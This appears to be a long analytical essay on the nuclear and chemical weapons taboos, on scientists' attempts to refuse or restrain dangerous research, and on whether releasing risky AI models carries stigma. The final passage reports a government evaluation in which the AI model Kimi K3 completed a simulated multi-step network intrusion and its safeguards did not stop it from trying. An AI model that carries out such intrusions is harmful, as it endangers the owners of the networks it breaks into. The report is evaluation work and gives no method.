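In a survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) randomly assigned Americans to read versions of a story that varied the military advantage of nuclear weapons over conventional ones. People were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when they were better at destroying an important target. Most opponents seemed to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This fear is closer to the prudence Paul describes than to Tannenwald's taboo.

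Ordinary polls had suggested a stronger aversion to nuclear use. Approval of the atomic bombings of Japan has fallen for decades. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 35 percent of Americans thought them justified, 31 percent did not, and the rest were unsure. But Japan is now an ally, and people answering these polls do not have to choose between a bombing and a costly invasion. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to put Americans in a position like Truman's.

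The polling company YouGov ran the survey in July 2015 with a representative sample (620 people, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*). Respondents read a mock news article in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the fighting stalls. The president can either march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

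The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the results for three versions of the bombing:

| Attack on Mashhad | Preferred it to the ground invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67 percent |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6 percent |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 47.7 percent |

Just over 59 percent of respondents said they would support a president who ordered either of the nuclear strikes. In another version, diplomacy could end the war if Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, stayed on as a spiritual leader. According to War on the Rocks, more than 40 percent still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians, which looks more like revenge than a wish to save soldiers.

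The first two rows of the table are the most informative about the taboo because the number of deaths is the same in both. The 11-point difference between them is a rough measure of how much people minded that the weapon was nuclear. Some of them may have been thinking of fallout or precedent, so the part due to moral objection could be smaller. If the 620 people were split evenly among three or four groups, the difference also has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

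Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, but told everyone that the United States would probably win it. When the article mentioned political tension but no troop deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Support passed 20 percent with only 100 expected troop deaths and reached half with 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent.

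The researchers then gave everyone a choice among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one. Among people who had at first seen only the larger strike, support for using some nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. In this group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller bomb. One of them hated thinking this way but found it "kind of like a bargain". People who rejected all nuclear weapons, whatever their size, would not have switched when offered a smaller one.

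Slovic and colleagues also asked about eight views they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more of these views were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose one, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared people with similar punitive views. Women supported the strikes more than men did whenever the article gave a number of American deaths, but less when it gave none.

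The researchers take the rise in support as evidence against a taboo. But about 70 percent of all choices favored the ground war, and half of the respondents rejected the smaller strike even to save 40,000 American soldiers. Many said that killing civilians was wrong or that other countries would feel free to use their own bombs. Some of these people may hold a real taboo, but the study cannot show how many because it had no conventional bombing for comparison. People who refuse to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon may also refuse to do it with any other weapon.

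Support was lower than in 2015, but this does not show that Americans have changed their minds. The new sample came from an online panel balanced by party and sex, and more than four-fifths of its members had at least some college education.

Other publics respond much as Americans do. Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks*. Support for using nuclear weapons depended on whether they were more effective than the conventional options, and it was higher among people who valued their compatriots' lives more highly or favored retribution. Support fell as civilian deaths rose, which is evidence of moral concern, but that concern would apply to any weapon. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* reports that an Israeli survey found considerable openness to nuclear use even though its sample included Arab citizens, who tend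 to be less willing to use force.

A taboo also depends on what people think when another country breaks it. Schwartz, another political scientist, described in Lawfare his experiments in the United States and India, which varied the country using nuclear weapons. People supported nuclear use by an ally or partner as much as use by their own government. Even when a foreign country was responsible, between 37 and 54 percent approved. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the experiments left out much of the fear of escalation. Still, a leader who expected friendly countries to condemn a nuclear attack might be overestimating how much their publics would object.

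### People who hide what they think

All of these surveys depend on people answering honestly. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, suspected that some Americans who said they opposed gas did not mean it, so they used list experiments, which let people indicate an embarrassing opinion without stating it directly.

A list experiment randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as one in favor of using chemical weapons. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody knows which people. If only 15 percent admit to that opinion when an interviewer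 asks them directly, about another 15 percent are hiding it.

In three experiments, Blair and colleagues found that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misreport their opinion of chemical weapons when asked directly. They also extended the idea of insincere opposition to cover nuclear weapons and political elites. According to a 2022 summary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, people who hide their support for chemical weapons could vote for a president who wanted to use gas, just as supporters of torture might vote for a candidate who favors it. A shock on the scale of the September 11 attacks might also lead them to express that support openly.

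These results show that opposition to gas is shallower than ordinary polls suggest. But people hide an opinion only if they expect others to think less of them for it, so the concealment is evidence that gas carries a stigma, even among people who don't share the moral judgment behind it.

### Surveys and real decisions

Answers to these surveys don't kill anyone, and Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the experiments also use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Their own experiment used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 presidential campaign. In real politics, a particular leader proposes using nuclear weapons, and party loyalty may matter more than the details of the target.

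A real war could move opinion in either direction. Sagan and Valentino admit that they can't recreate the emotions of 1945, but they call their experiment a conservative test, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). They evidently expect people to be more willing to use the bomb during a war. Carpenter and Montgomery disagree in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated a key question from the Iran survey with variations, found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Sagan and Valentino stand by their figures in a published debate with their critics, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*

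Carpenter and Montgomery are probably right that people in a real crisis would hear arguments that a short survey leaves out. Allies would object, and generals and lawyers might too. But people would also see the funerals of American soldiers. In the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, giving people a figure for military deaths was enough to raise support for using the bomb.

A more basic reply is that the public does not decide whether to use the weapons. Presidents and their advisers know more about them than survey respondents do, and some, such as Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, have held stricter views about their use, which a survey of ordinary voters can't measure. Researchers have tried using wargames and virtual reality to simulate real decisions more closely, though the players still know that they are in a game.

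Public opinion still matters because leaders pay attention to it. Officers become wary of recommending force that the public opposes, and politicians change their views when they see polls. Eisenhower and Dulles backed away from nuclear weapons largely because they expected an outcry. The surveys suggest that another president might not face one, at least at home during a bloody war. If leaders hold back because they expect the public to object, their restraint may disappear once they believe it won't.

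*Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence from this research impressive but contested, and finds that it supports a limited role for norms in public attitudes. The article also argues that the research is theoretically weak because it treats every reason for restraint as either rational calculation or a moral norm. The people in these surveys mix the two. For example, a respondent who opposes a nuclear strike because it would turn the world against the United States is calculating, but the harm they want to avoid comes from other people's moral judgment.

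### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

The long record of non-use does not prove that something strong caused it. Eighty years without nuclear war are consistent with a strong taboo, but also with a weak one combined with good luck. Price and Tannenwald criticize a similar inference, that the weapons must have been useless because nobody used them.

The record since 1945 can establish little, because decades without nuclear use are plausible even if the annual risk is substantial. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without any. At 2 percent a year, the chance would be 19 percent. The annual risk would have to exceed about 3.6 percent for that chance to fall below 5 percent. Even a 1 percent annual risk would add up to a 63 percent chance of nuclear use over the next hundred years.

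Counting the years without nuclear use probably makes the record look more impressive than it is, since leaders weren't seriously tempted in most of them. If leaders came close to using nuclear weapons only ten times, with a 20 percent chance of going through with it each time, there would still be about a one in nine chance that they avoided it all ten times.

The record of nuclear restraint is also subject to survivorship bias. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be few political scientists left to conclude that the taboo was weak. People who are alive to study the question will tend to find no catastrophic war in the record, however great the danger was. The record is therefore poor evidence that the danger was low, though it doesn't show that the danger was high. This is a problem for those who credit deterrence as well as those who credit the taboo.

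Gas provides better evidence than nuclear weapons because governments have broken the taboo against it many times. Scholars can compare wars in which governments used gas with wars in which they did not, and see what happened to the governments that used it. For nuclear weapons, scholars have to rely on records of what leaders said when they considered using them.

### The size and kind of effect

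Tannenwald made a fairly modest claim in her 1999 article on the nuclear taboo. She called deterrence a "wrong or incomplete" explanation of non-use, but granted that luck had played some part and wrote that without the stigma there "might" have been more use. She thought the norm was not yet fully robust. Three years earlier, she and Price had made the stronger claim that there would have been more use without the nuclear and chemical taboos.

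It is reasonable to think that the taboo on gas restrained armies. They accepted nearly every other new weapon of the First World War, and gas would have been useful in later wars. The stigma helped keep gas out of ordinary training and equipment, so commanders in the next war were less able and less inclined to use it. But the stigma did not protect people whose enemies had gas and expected neither retaliation nor serious punishment from outsiders.

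Fear of retaliation is probably the main restraint between nuclear-armed rivals, and nobody has found a way to measure what the nuclear taboo adds. The taboo matters more when a nuclear power fights a country without nuclear weapons. In the 1950s it meant that a nuclear attack would do more political damage than American leaders wanted to accept, and by 1991 they hardly considered one. But in both periods they had other ways to fight or could live with an unsatisfactory result.

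Most of this restraint depends on what leaders expect other people to think. Some officials and part of the public seem to think using nuclear weapons is simply wrong, but many people will accept it if it saves enough of their own country's soldiers. The evidence therefore suggests that the taboo can stop a government from using a weapon for convenience or a modest advantage. It gives much less reason to expect restraint from a government that is losing thousands of soldiers and believes the weapon would end the war.

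## When have scientists refused dangerous work, and what difference did it make?

A government losing a war may use any weapon it has, so it matters whether scientists agree to build that weapon. Some scientists have tried to stop dangerous work by refusing to take part, withholding results, warning the public, or shunning colleagues who continued.

Refusal, secrecy, warnings and shunning depend on different numbers of people. A refusal does little if somebody equally able takes the job, and a secret is safe only if everyone who could make the same discovery keeps quiet. A few famous scientists may be enough for a warning. Shunning works only if the offender wants the respect of the people shunning them.

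### Withholding results

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began trying to keep the atomic bomb secret before anyone knew how to build one. In 1934 he patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron striking an atom knocks loose more neutrons, which strike other atoms. He persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share their dangerous results only with each other. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money.

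The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 made the danger much more real. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and saw no reason for alarm, while Szilard thought it more cautious to assume that it would work. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a cable might follow asking him to hold back his results. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

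Szilard then came close to succeeding. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to have the *Physical Review* delay the Columbia group's papers. Under Szilard's scheme, physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but editors would postpone printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists offered their support, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

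In April, Joliot's team cabled a refusal, saying the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported similar findings. They were mistaken, since that report concerned stray neutrons of no use for a chain reaction. Joliot also believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and needed publications to raise money for nuclear power. The request had come from two refugees with little standing, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have been more persuasive. Later that month, Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research.

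In 1940, with Europe at war, Szilard had more success. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded the Princeton physicist Louis Turner to hold back one that described a route to plutonium. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later overestimated how many neutrons carbon absorbs and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. That June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without government involvement.

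Weart believes publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (2015), from the Californian research institute MIRI, summarizes a more cautious case study by Katja Grace. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. Her view is easier to defend, since Germany never paid for the enormous factories a bomb required. Szilard was not trying to prevent the bomb altogether. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt that one was possible.

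### Refusing to take part

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944, General Groves shook him by remarking over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

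According to *Rotblat Account*, the scientists who stayed on the bomb project most often told Rotblat that they were curious whether the calculations would turn out to be right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He counted all of these people among a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

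Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. Security officers had accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved this, but the head of intelligence still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His refusal therefore could not encourage anyone else to leave. He had more influence later, as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. He and the Pugwash organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

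In April 1957 eighteen West German physicists, known as the "Göttingen Eighteen", publicly refused to help produce, test or use nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted battlefield nuclear weapons for the new West German army and had described them as little more than advanced artillery. The physicists replied, in a declaration reproduced in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, that each one would be about as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. They urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. The signers included Max Born; Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission; and Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project.

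The scientists gave up very little by refusing. West Germany had already renounced developing atomic weapons when it joined NATO, according to German History in Documents and Images, so nobody was asking them to build any. But the refusal drew attention to their warning. The Spectator (1957) reported that a large section of public opinion admired them, while Adenauer and his defense minister treated them as ill-informed meddlers. Adenauer still won an absolute majority in the election that September. The following March, the West German parliament accepted nuclear-capable weapons for the army, with the United States keeping control of the warheads.

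Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, finds that the signers had other motives besides moral responsibility, and that the declaration made them more prominent. He also credits it with giving later protest movements something to rally around. Mixed motives may be an advantage, because scientists are more likely to join a protest that helps their reputations than one that ends their careers.

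American scientists organized a much larger refusal in the 1980s against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles. They signed a pledge, since reprinted by the American Physical Society (APS), "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By May 1986 some 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

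The pledge's organizers argued that well-known universities would make SDI look respectable to Congress if they took part, so they were trying to deny it prestige more than labor. This was realistic, because SDI could manage without the signers. One of its officials said that it did very little basic research and that only a small share of engineers and technical staff had signed. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had little control over their funding, and some might have had to resign if they signed a pledge, so they wrote a letter to Congress instead.

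A survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists found 62 percent against deploying SDI and 23 percent in favor. But 77 percent supported basic laboratory research on it, which the signers were refusing to do. Evidently many physicists thought SDI was a bad policy but didn't find the research shameful. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted, and 57 percent backed a resolution to lend SDI no support. Reagan's shield was never built, but technical difficulty, cost and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain that.

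Biologists and chemists circulated a similar pledge against research for chemical and biological weapons, and more than 800 had signed it by October 1989. Signers promised not to do such work "knowingly", which left a large loophole. The Army described its growing biological program as defensive, so a scientist could sign the pledge and still work for the program in good conscience.

### Warning governments and the public

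Scientists who stayed on the atomic bomb project could still argue about how to use the bomb. In June 1945 James Franck, a German-born physicist, chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard, at the University of Chicago. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), addressed to the secretary of war, advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

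The committee reasoned that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, however much it kept secret. After that, only an international agreement could protect American cities. The committee thought other governments would not trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. If agreement proved impossible, using the bomb early would only start the arms race sooner.

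The committee's main reason for hope was Americans' opposition to poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas but had not used them, and polls suggested that Americans would oppose using gas even to shorten the war against Japan. The committee thought this feeling was partly irrational, since it considered gas no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. But it expected Americans to feel the same way about atomic weapons once they understood them, and to support efforts to make their use impossible. Franck knew gas warfare at first hand, because the chemist Fritz Haber had recruited him for Germany's chlorine attacks in the First World War, according to Physics Today's *James Franck science and conscience*.

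Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, were unconvinced, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). That summer Szilard circulated a petition. According to the Nuclear Museum, it quickly gathered signatures at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee until military authorities stopped it, arguing that it revealed that a usable bomb existed. The public heard none of this before Hiroshima.

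Franck's committee was wrong about how Americans would first react to the bombings, since a large majority approved of them. But over the next decade, campaigners taught the public to associate the bomb with poison, and Dulles complained of a taboo. The committee also estimated that other countries might need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

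Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had more success after he gave up on secret advice. He spent the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he wrote a sharply critical report on chemical and biological weapons. The agency filed it away. Primack and von Hippel write in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* that he had used secret information to give the report authority, but later thought this had limited the number of people who could read it.

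Meselson had found that American policy was changing in small steps that few people noticed. The Army's field manual used to say that the United States would use gas or germs only in retaliation. The 1956 edition said instead that no treaty in force prevented their use. Meselson argued that it made no sense for a country with a huge nuclear arsenal to develop cheap weapons that smaller countries and terrorists could copy.

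He avoided publicity at first because he feared it would interest other governments in the weapons. By 1966 the United States was using herbicides and tear gas on such a scale in Vietnam that he no longer saw any point in keeping quiet. He and a colleague, John Edsall, started a petition asking President Lyndon Johnson to review the policy, stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam, and renew the old promise not to use gas or germs first. They approached moderate scientists before liberal ones, expecting the liberals to follow.

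By February 1967, more than 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel Prize winners and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences, had signed the petition to President Johnson against chemical and biological warfare, Kramer reported in *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*. In the covering letter, Bloch, Bloch and colleagues (1967) also urged Johnson to bring the United States into the Geneva Protocol.

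Johnson seems to have ignored the petition, but it helped interest journalists in the subject. The cause gained more from an incident in March 1968, when nerve gas drifted from an Army test site in Utah and more than 6,000 sheep died, and from the Army taking over a year to fully admit its responsibility. When Nixon took office in 1969, his administration had no stake in the programs his predecessors had expanded. Meselson could also reach Nixon through Henry Kissinger, who had been Meselson's neighbor.

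Nixon had several reasons to give up biological weapons, so it is hard to say how much Meselson contributed to that decision. The decision on toxins three months later is better evidence of Meselson's influence. Officials offered Nixon three options: keep toxins, keep only those that chemists could synthesize, or give them all up. Primack and von Hippel write that Nixon went further than any of his government advisers recommended and gave up all toxins, as Meselson and other critics wanted. Few scientists could campaign as Meselson did. He estimated that he had spent at least a quarter of his time on the issue since 1963, and about half from 1969 to 1971.

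### Those who did the work, and how colleagues treated them

Many more scientists worked willingly on weapons programs. Haber, a leading chemist of his time, promoted chlorine as a weapon and supervised the attack at Ypres in person. Otto Hahn served in Haber's gas unit and signed the Göttingen declaration four decades later.

The American Chemical Society opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, and around 1959 it sponsored speeches by generals who wanted more money for gas and germ weapons and less public hostility to them. Annual spending on these weapons more than tripled under President Kennedy, reaching $300 million by 1964. Camp Detrick in Maryland, the center of the American germ weapons program, employed about 4,000 staff and researchers, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and the Soviet program later employed many more.

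Colleagues seldom shunned these scientists for what they made. A year after the First World War, Haber received a Nobel Prize for his method of making ammonia. Allied scientists kept Germans out of international scientific bodies until 1926, but the exclusion covered even Germans who had nothing to do with gas, and it didn't apply to the Allies' own gas chemists. According to Max Born, the British physicist Ernest Rutherford refused to meet Haber in 1933 because of his work on gas weapons, but by then Haber was a refugee near the end of his life.

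Edward Teller, the leading promoter of the hydrogen bomb, lost many friends in 1954 because he had testified against Oppenheimer at a security hearing. Most of them had stayed on good terms with him while he worked on the bomb.

Opponents of SDI discussed pressuring colleagues but mostly decided against it. Physics Today reported in 1985 that some at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from campus. One university official thought they dropped the idea because they feared an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared their concern about SDI but urged extreme caution about pressuring researchers.

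Scientists who refused could also face retaliation. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he did not particularly want the department to fund people who openly rejected its aims, even for basic research.

### When biologists restrained their own field

Biologists have had more success restraining research their own colleagues wanted to do. By the early 1970s they could splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about splicing in genes from animal viruses.

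In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to allow safer experiments in ordinary laboratories, require sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory for riskier ones, and postpone a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, made these recommendations conditions of its grants. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

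Berg's pause is the classic example of scientific self-restraint. Biologists broadly observed it, though it lasted only about seven months and they expected to resume their experiments. The organizers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that Berg seems to have largely chosen the participants himself. Meselson, an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, did not attend. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was expanding its secret weapons program, which an agreement among academic biologists could not affect.

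Influenza researchers tried a similar pause in January 2012, after two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year, then resumed because they had never agreed that the work was wrong.

Scientists shunned a colleague for creating gene-edited babies. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. He said he had tried to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and speakers at a conference in Hong Kong condemned it to his face. His university fired him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

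Many countries already had laws against creating gene-edited babies, and scientists had called it irresponsible in 2015, so the norm existed before He Jiankui broke it. But several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, and none publicly raised the alarm. The stigma was therefore much stronger after the births became public than when colleagues could still have prevented them.

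The condemnation of He Jiankui seems to have discouraged imitators. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. But the ban may not last. By late 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and said it would proceed only if the technique proved safe. Much of the objection to He's work concerned safety and his deception of the parents, and the safety objection would weaken as the technique improved.

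### The call not to build mirror life

Biologists have made their most ambitious attempt at restraint by trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria before anyone is able to make them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. Its proteins are built from left-handed components, for example, and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form.

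In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

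Some of the 38 had worked towards this goal themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a US government grant for research on mirror cells but gave up the project. Because these scientists had their own research to lose, others had less reason to suspect them of merely wanting to hold back competitors.

The group wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks them down slowly and they may make good drugs. Scientists still disagree about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make such drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou, China, who makes mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror molecules. The same year, a committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and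 cultural agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells.

Governments have moved more slowly, and for now the restraint consists mainly of scientists choosing not to begin work on mirror life. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which a member of Franck's committee helped found, listed mirror life among the threats behind its Doomsday Clock and said the world had no plan to deal with it. The signatories had estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

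### What the successes share

| Case | Who had to agree | Who controlled money or publication | Act given up | Cost of abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Laboratories in several countries | Separate journals and funders | Publishing some results | Credit and funding | Failed |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American physicists | A few editors and one committee | Publishing some results | Delayed credit | Mostly held |
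| SDI pledge, 1986 | Academics and a much larger group of engineers | The Pentagon | Taking SDI money | Research grants | Thousands signed, but work continued |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | A small new field | A few journals and public funders | Certain experiments | A few months | Held |
| Gene-edited babies | Specialists with access to clinics | Universities, hospitals and governments | Starting pregnancies with edited embryos | Small for most researchers | One known offender |
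| Mirror bacteria | A handful of laboratories | A few large funders | Building a mirror cell | Small so far | Not yet tested |

The successful cases were mostly in small fields whose members knew each other and depended on the same funders or journals. Breit could censor American work on fission because nearly every important paper passed through a few editors. The organizers of the SDI pledge had no such control, because the Pentagon could pay other scientists to do the work.

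The forbidden work was also narrow in scope. Biologists after 1974 could do most of their usual research, and chemists who avoid mirror bacteria can still make mirror-image drugs. The physicists of 1939 also tried to keep only a narrow set of results secret, but those results were the most exciting in their field.

In many of the other cases, scientists may have held back because they had little to lose by it. Gene-edited babies are a good example, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Such restraint is still useful, but it is poor evidence of what scientists will do when a discovery promises wealth or victory.

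Meselson's campaign had few of these advantages. He could not stop the Army's scientists from working or cut off their money, but he could help persuade a president who could do both. Scientists probably need the government's help to end a government program, and they don't always get it. Franck's committee had equally eminent members and failed to persuade Stimson.

Forgoing mirror bacteria could also become a greater sacrifice. The bacteria might one day make mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can, which was one of the original reasons for wanting to build them. A company that expected to profit from such a drug would have a much stronger reason to build them than the academics who have given up the idea so far.

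## Is releasing a dangerous AI model stigmatized today?

Releasing an AI model that could help attackers has rarely disgraced anyone. Governments that use poison gas nearly always deny it, and He Jiankui lost his job after he announced the birth of gene-edited babies. If reckless release carried a similar stigma, a developer accused of it would deny it or apologize, and might lose colleagues and customers. In some of the best-known disputes since 2019, critics have been harder on the company that withheld a model than on those that released one.

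### GPT-2 and GPT-4chan

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose. The company published a small version but held back the full one because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers made fun of the decision. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might spread fake news too. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of making its work hard to reproduce.

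OpenAI released larger versions in stages. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI published the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release wasn't very useful because others could easily reproduce the work, but she thought it might set a precedent. In the view of The Decoder, which quotes her, a different precedent emerged, in which developers tested and secured their models before releasing them.

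In June 2022, researchers came closer to shaming someone for a release. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained a model called GPT-4chan on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racism. His bots posted on the board about 15,000 times in a day without disclosing that they were bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where more than a thousand people downloaded it.

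Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan and then blocked downloads. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate and said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. More than 300 people signed an open letter condemning Kilcher's actions, written by two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich. Liang and Reich accepted that a researcher might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it, but they did not think Kilcher had one. They also admitted that their field had no shared norms for releasing models.

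Kilcher did not apologize. He called the bots a prank and said his critics had not shown him any instance of harm. Within a year he was helping to lead OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project with thousands of volunteers, so the letter hardly made him an outcast. The case is also a weak precedent for stigmatizing reckless release, because GPT-4chan was offensive but gave nobody the means to cause mass harm.

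### The release of Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service and said it would publish the weights on July 27. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website design, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), though Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the best closed models overall. Customers rushed to use K3, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that after three days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

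The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3 before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it well behind the best American models at hacking. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers therefore concluded that K3 could break into small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in, and they found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

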